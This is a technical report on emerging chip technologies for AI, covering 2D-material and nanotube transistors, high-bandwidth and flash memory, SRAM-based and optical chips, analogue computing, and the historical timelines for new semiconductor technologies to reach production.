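In *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (2025), Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues at Penn State describe a computer that uses both types of transistor, with n-type ones made from MoS₂ and p-type ones from tungsten diselenide (WSe₂). It has a single instruction, which programs repeat to perform more complicated operations. It runs at up to 25 kHz on less than 3 volts, and each switching event takes about 100 picojoules, around 4 million times the energy needed to charge the wire attached to an average H100 transistor. Particle.news' *Penn State Builds First Computer Made Entirely from 2D Materials* reports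 that the team made over 1,000 transistors, though the computer may not use them all.

| Processor | Channel | Transistors | Clock rate | Reported yield | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2019 | Nanotubes | 14,702 | 10 kHz | 14,400 of 14,400 test gates | Simple programs |
| Peking University, 2024 | Nanotubes | 3,000 | Not given | Not given | Recognising digits |
| Fudan, 2025 | MoS₂ | 5,900 | 1 kHz | 99.77% of inverters | 32-bit instructions |
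| Penn State, 2025 | MoS₂ and WSe₂ | Over 1,000 | 25 kHz | Not given | Simple operations |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | Silicon | 208 billion | About 1.8 GHz | n/a | Training and running AI models |

The Blackwell chip has about 14 million times as many transistors as MIT's processor, and its clock is about 70,000 times as fast as Penn State's. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had roughly as many transistors as Fudan's chip but ran 2,000 times as fast, at 2 MHz.

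The materials can switch faster than this. Ghosh and colleagues attribute their low clock rate to parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge in wires and overlapping layers. In 2020 Peking University researchers made a ring of five nanotube inverters that oscillated at over 8 GHz, though a full processor would be slower.

### Better results from single transistors

Some of the best measurements come from less common 2D semiconductors. In 2023 a Peking University team reported a 0.5-volt indium selenide transistor with a 10 nm channel. It carried 83% of the current that would flow if nothing scattered its electrons, a higher fraction than in any reported silicon transistor. Changing the current tenfold required a 75-millivolt change in gate voltage, compared with the theoretical minimum of 60 millivolts.

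In 2025 another team at the university built a transistor from bismuth oxyselenide with the gate wrapped around the channel. It also ran at 0.5 volts, needed 62 millivolts per tenfold change in current, and carried over 1 milliamp per micrometre of channel width. According to news reports, it was 40% faster than the best silicon transistors and used 10% less energy. Those figures are for the transistor alone, so a whole processor would probably gain less.

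Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Sweden's Chalmers University of Technology showed in August 2026 that transistors with a single-layer channel keep their performance when made very small.

The most important result of 2026 for manufacturing probably came from imec, ASML and TSMC. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026) reports that 94% of the devices on a 300 mm wafer worked. The wafer carried both n-type MoS₂ and p-type WSe₂ transistors, with channels as short as 28 nm. The distance from one gate to the next was 50 nm, which ASML's Etienne De Poortere calls compatible with the most advanced process nodes. Both types turn off at a gate voltage of zero, as standard logic requires.

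### What still stands in the way of a large chip

The table gives some of the best published values. The targets are approximate, since they depend on the design of the chip.

| Problem | Best reported | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotube purity | 99.9999% semiconducting | 99.999999% for a million gates, or 99.99% with restricted designs |
| Nanotube density | 100–200 per micrometre | About 200, evenly spaced |
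| Contact resistance, MoS₂ | 42 ohm-micrometres | Below about 100, with contacts under 20 nm long |
| Insulator | Equivalent to about 1 nm of silicon dioxide | Below 1 nm, with few defects |
| Growth temperature, MoS₂ | Below 300 °C | Below about 400 °C over finished wiring |
| Working 2D transistors, 300 mm wafer | 94% | All but a few per trillion, unless the design tolerates faults |

**Purity.** A metallic nanotube conducts whether the gate is on or off, so it wastes power and can make a logic gate produce the wrong output. MIT's chip contained over 10 million nanotubes of about 99.99% purity, so around 1,000 were metallic. Hills and colleagues found that some pairs of logic gates tolerate metallic nanotubes much better than others, and designed the processor without the vulnerable pairs. This lets a million-gate circuit tolerate a 10,000 times larger share of metallic nanotubes, but adds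 up to 10% to its energy use, 10% to its delay and 20% to its area. An AI chip has tens of thousands of times as many gates as that circuit, so it would need purer nanotubes or circuits that can work around faults.

Hills and colleagues soaked each wafer in a solution of nanotubes until it held 40 to 60 nanotubes per micrometre. Clumps of nanotubes also stuck to the surface, so the team coated the wafer with a polymer that held the single nanotubes in place, then shook the clumps off with ultrasound. This reduced the number of clumps more than 250-fold.

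Density matters more as transistors shrink. At 50 nanotubes per micrometre, a channel 30 nm wide would contain 1.5 on average. If they landed at random, the share of transistors with none would be:

e^(−1.5) ≈ 22%

At 200 nanotubes per micrometre, the average rises to six per transistor, but about 0.25% of transistors would still have none. Manufacturers therefore have to control the spacing of the nanotubes as well as their density. In 2020, Peking University researchers reported aligned arrays of 100 to 200 nanotubes per micrometre on a 100 mm wafer.

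**Contacts.** Depositing metal on a 2D semiconductor often damages it. Metal atoms knock sulfur out of the surface of MoS₂, and the resulting defects block current. Zavidovsky's colleagues tried to prevent this by growing a few atomic layers of titanium dioxide between the metal and the semiconductor. Nanjing University researchers reached 42 ohm-micrometres in 2023 with contacts made from antimony. If a transistor carries 1 milliamp per micrometre, two contacts of 100 ohm-micrometres each use up:

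0.001 A/µm × 2 × 100 ohm-µm = 0.2 volts

That is nearly a third of a 0.7-volt supply. Laboratory devices often have large contacts to keep resistance low, but these prevent transistors from being packed closely. The contacts in one of imec's devices are only 19 nm long.

Chipmakers usually grow the gate insulator one atomic layer at a time, starting from chemical bonds on the surface. A 2D semiconductor has almost no free bonds, so the insulator forms unevenly and scatters the charge below it. A team from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, Academia Sinica and TSMC found a way to grow it more evenly. DonanımHaber's *Araştırmacılar, 2D yarı iletkenlerde önemli bir darboğazı aşmayı başardı* reports that the team oxidised a thin film of aluminium on MoS₂ to form 0.42 nm of alumina. Hafnium dioxide, a common gate insulator, then grew smoothly on top, and the transistors kept most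 of their mobility.

Another approach is to make the insulator separately and lay it on the semiconductor. Kiến Thức's *Vật liệu bán dẫn hai chiều dùng cho transistor xếp chồng* describes a *Nature* paper from November 2026 in which researchers did this with a single crystal of titanium dioxide. Their transistors switched at close to the theoretical limit. They also stacked n-type and p-type transistors to make inverters that use less than a picowatt when idle. At that rate, 100 billion inverters would leak less than 0.1 watts. These are still test circuits, and they don't show that a perfect crystal can be transferred across a 300 mm wafer.

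**P-type transistors.** MoS₂ naturally makes n-type transistors, and p-type 2D transistors have long performed worse. *Imec advances 2D-material device technology for future logic scaling* (Adhimi, 2025) reports a record from imec for p-type transistors made with a single layer of WSe₂. The p-type devices on the 2026 wafer came close to the best laboratory ones. Nanotubes can make either type. Hills and colleagues used platinum contacts for p-type transistors and titanium for n-type, with a different oxide coating on each.

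High-quality MoS₂ usually grows at well over 600 °C, which would ruin metal wiring already on the wafer. Fudan grew its material on sapphire, while imec transferred its 2D layers onto wafers with contacts already in place. In 2023, an MIT group grew MoS₂ directly on 200 mm wafers below 300 °C. Nanotubes avoid the problem because they are made separately and deposited from a liquid. MIT's entire nanotube process stayed below 325 °C, compared with steps above 1,000 °C for silicon transistors, so the team could put wiring both above and below the transistors.

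**Defects.** Fudan's figure of 99.77% sounds high, but its chip has as many transistors as 2,950 inverters. If each inverter-sized piece had an independent 99.77% chance of working, the chance that a whole chip worked would be:

0.9977^2,950 ≈ 0.1%

Defects tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably higher. Even so, no chip with billions of transistors would work at the same failure rate. Imec's 94% yield is lower still, although its transistors were much smaller and counted as working only if their highest current was over 100,000 times their lowest. MIT's test had the best yield of these results, with no failures in 14,400 logic gates containing 57,600 transistors, but those transistors were very large by current standards.

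### When chipmakers expect to use them

Much of the industry uses imec's roadmap for planning. In imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, stacked silicon transistors (CFETs) start at the A7 node, nominally 0.7 nm, and continue to at least A3. A3 is expected by 2038 (Tom's Hardware, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*) and A2 in about 2041 (alwaysbecurious, 2026, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*). 2D transistors come later, at a node below 0.2 nm in 2046, according to the technology site Wccftech.

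Others expect 2D transistors to reach production sooner. IT之家's *有助于突破摩尔定律极限，台积电等研发出单层二硫化钼MoS2顶栅极晶体管* (2026) cites unnamed industry sources who expect MoS₂ to enter production at around the A7 (0.7 nm) node. Wccftech dates the first nodes below 1 nm to 2034, which would make this forecast about 12 years earlier than the previous one. Imec's researchers, in a paper summarised by Semiconductor Engineering, also expect 2D logic to follow silicon CFETs.

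TSMC, Intel and Samsung all do research on 2D transistors, but none has announced a production process that uses them. In presentations, TSMC has shown 2D materials and nanotubes as possible successors to CFETs, without giving a date. Its chief technology officer, Min Cao, says the company's work with imec reduces the risk of moving new materials from the laboratory to the factory. Imec also sees uses for 2D transistors in a chip's wiring layers and on the back of the wafer. These uses could come earlier because the transistors there don't have to match the best silicon logic.

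Forecasts for nanotubes have been too optimistic. In 2019 Max Shulaker, who led the MIT project, said the arrival of nanotube processors was "no longer a question of if, but when", according to TechSpot's *Existing processors could get a boost from swapping silicon for carbon nanotubes*. He said products could be on sale in as little as five years. Seven years later, no company sells a nanotube processor that competes with silicon.

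### A possible way around EUV

Chinese chipmakers have a stronger reason to change materials because export controls keep them from buying EUV machines. If a thin channel made transistors faster at sizes that DUV machines can print, a Chinese factory could improve its chips without printing finer patterns. Low-temperature processing could also let the factory add a second layer of transistors above the first.

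*A Valuable and Low-Budget Process Scheme of Equivalized 1 nm Technology Node Based on 2D Materials* proposes replacing the silicon CFETs of a 1 nm process with stacked sheets of MoS₂. It predicts 28% to 36% higher frequency at the same power. This would roughly match the gain from two process generations, since TSMC's figures for N2P and A16 imply a combined gain of about 29% over N3E. The researchers made some MoS₂ transistors with two stacked channels, but the comparison with silicon relies on modelling.

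Chinese developers are already trying to move from single chips to regular production. CNews reports that Shanghai Atomic Technology opened a demonstration line for MoS₂ WUJI processors in January 2026. The first uses will probably be modest. According to Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025), the Fudan team suggests using them for edge computing, which processes data in or near the device that collects it.

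For AI chips, 2D materials would solve only part of the lithography problem. The gate spacing in the imec result depended on EUV, which printed the pattern in a single exposure. TSMC's first 7 nm process reached a spacing of slightly under 60 nm with DUV, so Chinese factories might get close to imec's spacing, but only with several exposures per layer. Stacking transistors would fit more of them on each wafer, but every added layer would need its own exposures and could introduce new defects.

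## Technologies aimed at memory and data movement

Some engineers are working on memory and the connections between chips rather than the logic transistor. Several of their products are already on sale. Others want to replace digital arithmetic altogether, and most of their work has only reached test chips.

### Faster high-bandwidth memory

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as the previous generation, according to TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026). Samsung began mass production in February 2026 and rates each connection at 11.7 gigabits per second, as Lee (2026), in *Samsung races ahead of SK hynix with HBM4 rollout to Nvidia*, reports:

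2,048 connections × 11.7 gigabits/s ÷ 8 ≈ 3 terabytes/s per stack

Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads 22 terabytes per second from its HBM4 (Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia* (2026)), compared with 3.35 for the H100. At 22 terabytes per second, a single user of the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could get 220 tokens per second instead of 80. The bandwidths are manufacturers' ratings for one component, so real systems will be slower.

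Samsung says HBM4 is 40% more energy-efficient than the previous generation. But a stack can move nearly three times as much data, so at full speed it would use about twice the power.

HBM4 does little to ease the memory shortage, because it comes from the same factories as other DRAM. The bottom layer of each stack now also needs an advanced logic process, which Samsung provides itself and SK Hynix gets from TSMC. SK Hynix plans to add packaging and testing equipment for HBM4 in the first half of 2027, according to 권 (2026), *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*.

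Shorter HBM stacks could make the supply of DRAM go further. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix aim to ship eight-layer stacks in the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia reconsiders the memory for its Rubin Ultra chips. The same number of DRAM dies would make 1.5 times as many eight-layer stacks as 12-layer ones. Each eight-layer stack would hold a third less data but should be about as fast, since it has the same connections.

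The next version, HBM4E, is faster still. In June, SK hynix (2026) sent customers samples that run at up to 16 gigabits per second per connection, which would give about 4 terabytes per second with 2,048 connections.

### 3D DRAM

3D DRAM would fit more bits on a wafer by stacking memory cells inside each die, whereas HBM stacks finished DRAM dies. By Patel's count, each gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 170,000 DRAM wafers. Doubling the bits per wafer would cut that to 85,000.

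In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that TSMC had started planning to make 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request. TSMC replied that its business is making logic chips for other companies. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request* treats this as a denial, although TSMC did not say the report was wrong. *엔비디아가 부른 TSMC 'D램 개발'…삼성·SK '메모리 3강' 흔드나* reports that analysts at New Street Research suspect Nvidia asked for help stacking existing DRAM on top of a GPU. That would be much closer to the packaging work TSMC already does.

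TSMC mass-produced ordinary DRAM in 1997 and has obtained two American patents related to vertical DRAM since October 2025. But it would need new equipment and a new manufacturing process to make 3D DRAM, and even the established memory makers are years away from a product. Samsung aims to sell 3D DRAM in 2030, while Micron plans at least four more generations of flat DRAM first. Tom's Hardware concludes that 3D DRAM cannot relieve the shortage for at least five years. The speed and cost of 3D DRAM are unknown because there is no product to test.

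### High-bandwidth flash

Flash memory, which stores files in phones and solid-state drives, holds more data in the same space than DRAM, but it takes much longer to start reading and wears out after many writes. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) makes up for the slow start by reading from many parts of a stack at once.

SK Hynix and Sandisk published the first standards for high-bandwidth flash (HBF) in August 2026. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix, Sandisk unveil standards for high-bandwidth flash memory* (2026), they allow stacks of up to 512 gigabytes with speeds of about 0.4 to 3 terabytes per second. The maximum capacity is about eight to ten times that of an HBM4 stack, and the top speed is similar.

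HBF suits a model's parameters, which stay fixed during inference. The key-value cache grows with every token, so it would wear out the flash and should stay in HBM. In the earlier example, a chip with 192 gigabytes of HBM could serve only two users with 128,000-token texts, because the parameters filled more than half of its memory. Suppose three of the fastest HBF stacks held the parameters instead:

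| | HBM only | HBM and three HBF stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 2 | 5 |
| Time to read the parameters | 12.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Time to read the caches | 8 ms | 21 ms |
| Time per step | 21 ms | 21 ms |
| Tokens per second, total | 96 | about 240 |

The second column assumes that the chip can read both kinds of memory at the same time and that HBF reaches its specified speed, which nobody has yet shown in a product. Sandisk finished designing its first HBF die in August and plans to ship samples in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026). TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* puts the start of commercial use in late 2027 or 2028 and large demand from data centres closer to 2030. Google has joined the HBF consortium, but Nvidia has not.

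HBF would be made in flash factories instead of DRAM factories, though flash is also in short supply. Sandisk has no wafer factory of its own and shares production with Kioxia, which has not joined the consortium and is developing a different kind of fast flash (ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде*).

### Keeping the model on the chip

Processors also contain SRAM, a fast type of memory that sits beside the arithmetic units. SRAM typically uses six transistors for each bit, while DRAM needs only one transistor and a capacitor, so SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit.

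Nvidia's Groq 3 chip uses only SRAM. Nvidia got the design from the start-up Groq in December 2025, when it paid $20 billion for a licence and hired most of the company's engineers. Each chip holds about 500 megabytes, which it reads at 150 terabytes per second, nearly seven times as fast as a Rubin GPU reads its HBM. At 8-bit precision, its break-even point is:

1.23e15 FLOP/s ÷ 150e12 bytes/s ≈ 8 FLOP per byte

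The chip can therefore keep its arithmetic units busy with about four tokens at a time, compared with about 300 on an H100.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips at 3,431 tokens per second. The next-fastest public service reached 870. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the test used Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, and texts of 100,000 tokens. The measurement is independent and covers a whole system, but the comparison favors Nvidia's rack, which handled one request at a time on a private connection while the other services shared their machines among customers. The test also doesn't show the cost per token.

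Even on this rack, reading parameters takes up little of the time needed to produce a token. If all the chips read their shares at once, they would read the 31 gigabytes in less than a microsecond, but each token took about 290 microseconds. Most of that time is probably spent passing results between chips and waiting for each layer to finish.

The bigger problem is capacity. The 256 chips together hold 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU. Without counting caches, a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need 2,000 Groq chips, or nearly eight racks, compared with four Rubin GPUs.

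Groq 3 avoids both HBM and TSMC's factories, since Samsung makes it on a 4 nm process. Tom's Hardware says production has risen to about 15,000 wafers. If each yielded 50 working chips, their combined memory would be:

15,000 × 50 × 0.5 gigabytes = 375 terabytes

That equals the HBM on only about 1,300 Rubin GPUs, so SRAM cannot replace HBM on a large scale. Nvidia instead combines the two, using Rubin GPUs to process the prompt and Groq chips to help generate the answer. Nvidia says this is three to five times as good as Rubin alone on a model with two trillion parameters, but no outside group appears to have tested that claim.

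Cerebras, another American company, makes a single chip out of an entire wafer. It claims its newest system has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Rubin. The arithmetic is right (43,000 terabytes per second ÷ 22 ≈ 2,000), but it compares a machine built from whole wafers with a single GPU. Cerebras avoids the HBM shortage but still depends on TSMC, which makes its wafers.

### Optical links inside the package

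A data-centre switch normally sends electrical signals across a circuit board to plug-in modules, which convert them to light. The electrical signals weaken as they cross the board, and restoring them takes power. Co-packaged optics puts the converters in the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical path is much shorter.

Nvidia claims that this cuts the power for each 1.6-terabit-per-second port to a fifth. A plug-in module of that speed typically draws about 30 watts:

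Plug-in module: 30 W ÷ 1.6e12 bits/s ≈ 19 pJ per bit

Co-packaged optics: 19 ÷ 5 ≈ 4 pJ per bit

The saving for a whole data centre is much smaller. If each Rubin GPU has one 1.6-terabit connection to a network with three layers of switches, the network needs about five optical switch ports per GPU. Cutting each port from 30 watts to 6 would save 120 watts, or about 4% of the 2.9 kilowatts that each GPU and its supporting equipment use.

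Faster networks could matter more than the power saving. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that connecting all chips at NVLink speeds would allow training runs 20 times as large before efficiency started to fall. Cheaper optical links could help developers build such networks, but the switches now on sale use Ethernet, which gives each chip much less bandwidth than NVLink.

Nvidia began shipping these switches to selected partners in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers*, and has since announced full production. Lambda, a cloud company, says it has used Nvidia's optical switches to connect more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec. Broadcom sells a similar switch in small numbers, and Meta has tested it in its data centres.

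TrendForce expects sales of co-packaged optics (CPO) switches to grow in 2027 and 2028, according to UDN's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*. Few suppliers can make the optical parts reliably, and the switches compete with AI chips for advanced packaging.

### Analogue arithmetic

Analogue in-memory computing does arithmetic where the parameters are stored, which avoids moving them. Each memory cell stores a parameter as its conductance (how easily it lets current through), and the chip applies the input as a voltage. The current through each cell is the product of the two, and a shared wire adds the currents:

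output current = conductance₁ × voltage₁ + conductance₂ × voltage₂ + …

In 2023 IBM researchers described a chip in *Nature* with 35 million such cells. It did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times as many as an H100 does at 8 bits. That figure covers only the chip, and the H100 is far larger and more flexible. The team needed five chips to run a speech-recognition model with 45 million parameters. At that ratio, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 11,000 chips. The key-value cache would also be difficult to store in analogue cells, because they are slow to rewrite and many types wear out.

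Light-based processors also use analogue arithmetic. Input numbers set the brightness of light beams, components on the chip dim each beam according to a parameter, and detectors add up the light. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published results in *Nature* from a processor that ran image-recognition and language models and played Atari games. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* says the processor, called Envise, has four optical units with 128 × 128 multipliers each. Lightmatter gives its speed as 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its power as about 80 watts:

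65.5e12 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.8e12 operations per joule

An H100 performs about 1.4e12 operations per joule. Lightmatter's chip is roughly as efficient if the company counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Either way, computing with light has not yet clearly saved energy.

Envise would also do little about the memory bottleneck. Its optical units can hold only 65,536 parameters at a time, so each pass through a 100-billion-parameter model would require refilling them from ordinary memory about 1.5 million times.

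### Converting between analogue and digital

Other parts of an AI system are digital, so an analogue chip has to convert its inputs and outputs. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) estimates that a fast output converter uses about 0.05 picojoules (pJ) per step. The number of steps doubles with each extra bit of precision, so an 8-bit conversion takes 256 steps and about 13 pJ.

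A larger optical unit spreads that energy over more operations, because it needs only one output conversion for each sum:

| Numbers in each sum | Output precision | Conversion energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 bits | 0.7 pJ |
| 128 | 8 bits | 0.05 pJ |
| 128 | 12 bits | 0.8 pJ |
| H100 arithmetic, for comparison | 16 bits | 0.15 pJ |

The 8-bit unit with 128 inputs beats the H100's arithmetic, but adding four bits of precision makes it worse than the H100. These figures exclude the input converters, lasers and memory. Slower converters use less energy per step.

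Published designs show the same problem. *What is next for LLMs?* reports that converters filled more than half the chip in some light-based processors for transformers. Kaiser, Sunder and Jacob (2025), in *A Mixed-Signal Photonic SRAM-based High-Speed Energy-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core*, report 3 trillion operations per joule for their design, which is about what an H100 achieves at 8 bits, but their figure is for one component. The design has a supply advantage because it uses an older GlobalFoundries process instead of TSMC's scarce 3 nm lines.

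Analogue results also contain noise. PACE, a light-based processor from Lightelligence, reaches an average accuracy of 7.61 bits with temperature control and correction tables. It solves some optimisation problems about 100 times as fast as GPUs. But those problems tolerate noise, and can even benefit from it, so the speedup is weak evidence of how PACE would perform on language models.

Software is another obstacle, because engineers have spent years adapting AI programs to GPUs. Analogue chips also cannot do every step of a model efficiently. If matrix multiplication takes 80% of the running time, making it instant speeds up the whole program only fivefold, and less once conversions are counted. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, connected their processor to PyTorch, a standard AI programming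 tool, which makes it much easier to use, but the processor has only nine inputs and three outputs.

### Reversible and thermodynamic chips

Reversible circuits recover some of their switching energy by charging wires slowly, and could in principle go below Landauer's bound. If the voltage rises gradually over a time T, the loss is roughly:

energy lost ≈ (RC ÷ T) × CV²

Here R is the circuit's resistance, and RC is its natural response time. When T is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the ½CV² that sudden charging wastes. But the circuit runs several times more slowly, so doing the same amount of work in the same time requires several times as many chips. This could be worthwhile when electricity is scarce and chips are plentiful, which is the opposite of the situation in 2026. Vaire Computing, a British start-up, reported in 2025 that its first test chip had recovered some energy, but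 a test circuit doesn't show how much a complete processor would save.

Thermodynamic chips use the random motion of electrons to generate random samples, which some AI methods need in large numbers. In 2025 researchers at the start-up Normal Computing used a circuit board with eight coupled cells to draw samples and invert small matrices. Based on modelling, Extropic, another start-up, predicts that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. Both approaches could use ordinary chip factories. However, thermodynamic chips suit different algorithms from those behind today's language models, so developers would have to redesign their models.

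### What is ready to use

| Rank | Technology | Most advanced stage by November 2026 | Main supply constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HBM4 | Mass production | DRAM wafers |
| 2 | On-chip memory | Commercial sales | Advanced logic wafers |
| 3 | Co-packaged optics | Early commercial sales | Optical parts and advanced packaging |
| 4 | High-bandwidth flash | First die designed | Flash wafers |
| 5 | Analogue in-memory computing | Small chips | Low capacity per chip |
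| 6 | Light-based processors | Working prototypes | Still need ordinary memory |
| 7 | 3D DRAM | Development | New factories and equipment |
| 8 | Reversible computing | Test circuits | More chips for the same speed |
| 9 | Thermodynamic computing | Small test circuits | New algorithms |

The order of the lower rows is a judgement. For example, 3D DRAM is less developed than light-based processors, but all the large memory makers are working on it, and it would directly increase the supply of memory.

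Among the alternatives to HBM, on-chip memory has the clearest evidence of demand. Nvidia's Groq racks entered full production in August, and the cloud company Nebius expects to have some running by the end of the year (Avcıoğlu, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*, 2026). Cerebras expects sales of about $950 million in 2026 and has $26.1 billion of future business under contract, largely from OpenAI (CNA, *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*, 2026). Its forecast 2026 sales equal only about 2% of what OpenAI alone expects to spend on computing this year.

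Cerebras avoids HBM but still faces other shortages. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in November that the company lacked the capacity for a wide launch of Ultrafast, a faster service that OpenAI had previewed in August. Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026) reports that Cerebras expects almost no growth in cloud revenue in the fourth quarter because it cannot get enough data-centre space.

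## How long new chip technologies have taken to reach mass production

Most of the devices in the last three sections are still years away from mass production. The history of chips gives a range for how many years, but the range depends heavily on when you start counting, because the first device to show that an idea can work is often very different from the version a factory eventually makes.

| Technology | Early work | Version close to the final design | Volume production | Years from each |
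|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gates | 1996, Intel starts research | 2003, Intel's first complete transistors | 2007, Intel | 11 and 4 |
| FinFETs | 1989, Hitachi's device | 1999, Berkeley's device | 2011, Intel | 22 and 12 |
| Gate-all-around transistors | 1990, first silicon device | 2006, stacked silicon sheets | 2022, Samsung | 32 and 16 |
| EUV lithography | 1985, first printed pattern | 2006, ASML's first prototypes | 2019, Samsung and TSMC | 34 and 13 |
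| HBM | 2006–2008, development starts | 2013, first HBM | 2015, first graphics chip with HBM | 7–9 and 2 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* dates the FinFET proposal to 1998 and Intel's first products to 2012. *Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology* (Bohr and Mistry, 2011) puts the start of production in the second half of 2011. IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011) reports that Chenming Hu, who led the Berkeley work, told Intel's engineers in 2000 that FinFETs would take about ten years, and that he was off by one year.

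Ye, Ernst and Khare (2019), in *The Last Silicon Transistor*, expected limited production of gate-all-around chips around 2020. Samsung (2022) announced its first production in June 2022, and TSMC followed more than three years later.

HBM has the shortest intervals, probably because it stacks ordinary DRAM and needs no new kind of transistor. AMD began developing it in 2008 according to SemiWiki, or in 2006 or 2007 according to KitGuru's *AMD started to work on HBM technology nearly a decade ago*. However, SK hynix recalls that the market was not ready for its first HBM in 2013. AMD's first graphics card with HBM made little impact because the memory was too expensive, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025). HBM became the main bottleneck in AI chip production only in 2025, 12 years after the first product.

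### Four years at Intel

High-k metal gates had the shortest interval of any new transistor technology in the table, and Intel's engineers have described how they spent the time. By 2003, the insulator under a transistor's gate was only 1.2 nm thick, or about five atoms, and electrons were leaking through it. The gate's effect on the channel depends on:

capacitance ∝ k ÷ thickness

The dielectric constant, k, measures how strongly a material concentrates an electric field. An insulator with six times the k of silicon dioxide can be six times as thick, about 7 nm, and still give the gate the same control. The thicker layer lets far fewer electrons through.

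*The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) reports that every candidate insulator failed in the first two years of research. Charge got stuck in tiny gaps in the surface, so the test devices behaved differently each time they switched. The team solved this by building up the insulator one atomic layer at a time, a method chipmakers had not yet used to make processors. But the new transistors needed too much voltage to turn on and switched too slowly. Replacing the silicon gate with metal fixed both problems, but n-type and p-type transistors needed different metals.

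In mid-2003 Intel had transistors that carried more current at the same leakage than any others reported at the time, but it had not yet made both n-type and p-type versions on one wafer. By late 2004 it had enough evidence to commit its next generation of processors to the new design. In January 2006 it made a working memory chip with over a billion of the transistors. The first working processors came a year later, and Intel began selling them in November 2007.

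So the four years began only after about seven years of research, and Intel had help. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) reports that an American research centre with members from 14 universities tested hundreds of combinations of materials. The change was also fairly modest, since the channel was still silicon and the new process made each wafer only about 3% more expensive.

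### Why production takes so long

Engineers improve yield by trial and error. They change a step, make wafers, measure the results and try again. Each wafer takes about three months to make, so a team can complete only about four rounds a year if each round depends on finished chips from the previous one. Companies test many variations at once and use simpler test structures to get some answers sooner, but they still have to run the full process.

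The chips also have to keep working for years. Engineers speed up ageing by running them hot and at high voltage, but a standard test still lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A failure can send the team back to an earlier step. John Suehle of the American standards institute NIST told Physics Today that people had thought high-k materials could never be used commercially, because trapped charge made the transistors' behaviour drift over time.

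Sometimes the industry needs a completely new machine. Hiroo Kinoshita printed the first EUV pattern in 1985, but when he reported it the next year, many in the audience regarded it as "a big fish story" (Kinoshita (2005)). According to *EUV Lithography* (Naulleau (2019)), researchers at AT&T had printed 50 nm details by 1990, far finer than the chips of the time needed. Most of the next 29 years went into making the method fast and reliable enough for a factory. By 2019, commercial machines could print 145 wafers an hour.

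*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) shows how badly the industry misjudged how long extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would take to reach mass production. An American consortium led by Intel aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. In 2005 the light source was still too weak, and nobody could reliably make masks (the templates for the pattern) without defects. A conference speaker predicted that year that no one would ever make a profit from EUV. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, and chipmakers took another six years to sell products made with one.

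Chip designers also need software that predicts how each transistor will behave and a library of tested logic units to build circuits from. A commercial library has hundreds or thousands of units, compared with the 25 types in Fudan's MoS₂ processor. Samsung worked with four design-software companies before it started gate-all-around production. Hu thought the interaction between transistor and circuit design was probably a bigger obstacle for FinFETs than manufacturing.

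Older technology also keeps improving in the meantime. Engineers found ways to print finer patterns with DUV light, so progress continued despite the delay to EUV, and the new machines became less urgent. Strained silicon and high-k gates similarly extended the life of flat transistors before FinFETs replaced them. According to Semiconductor Engineering, chipmakers put off any new transistor or material for as long as they can because the change is such a large undertaking.

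### Technologies that did not replace silicon

Gallium arsenide is the closest precedent for graphene. Electrons are about six times as mobile in it as in silicon, and Hewlett-Packard researchers built logic circuits from it in 1974. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose it for the Cray-3. His company delivered one machine, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995.

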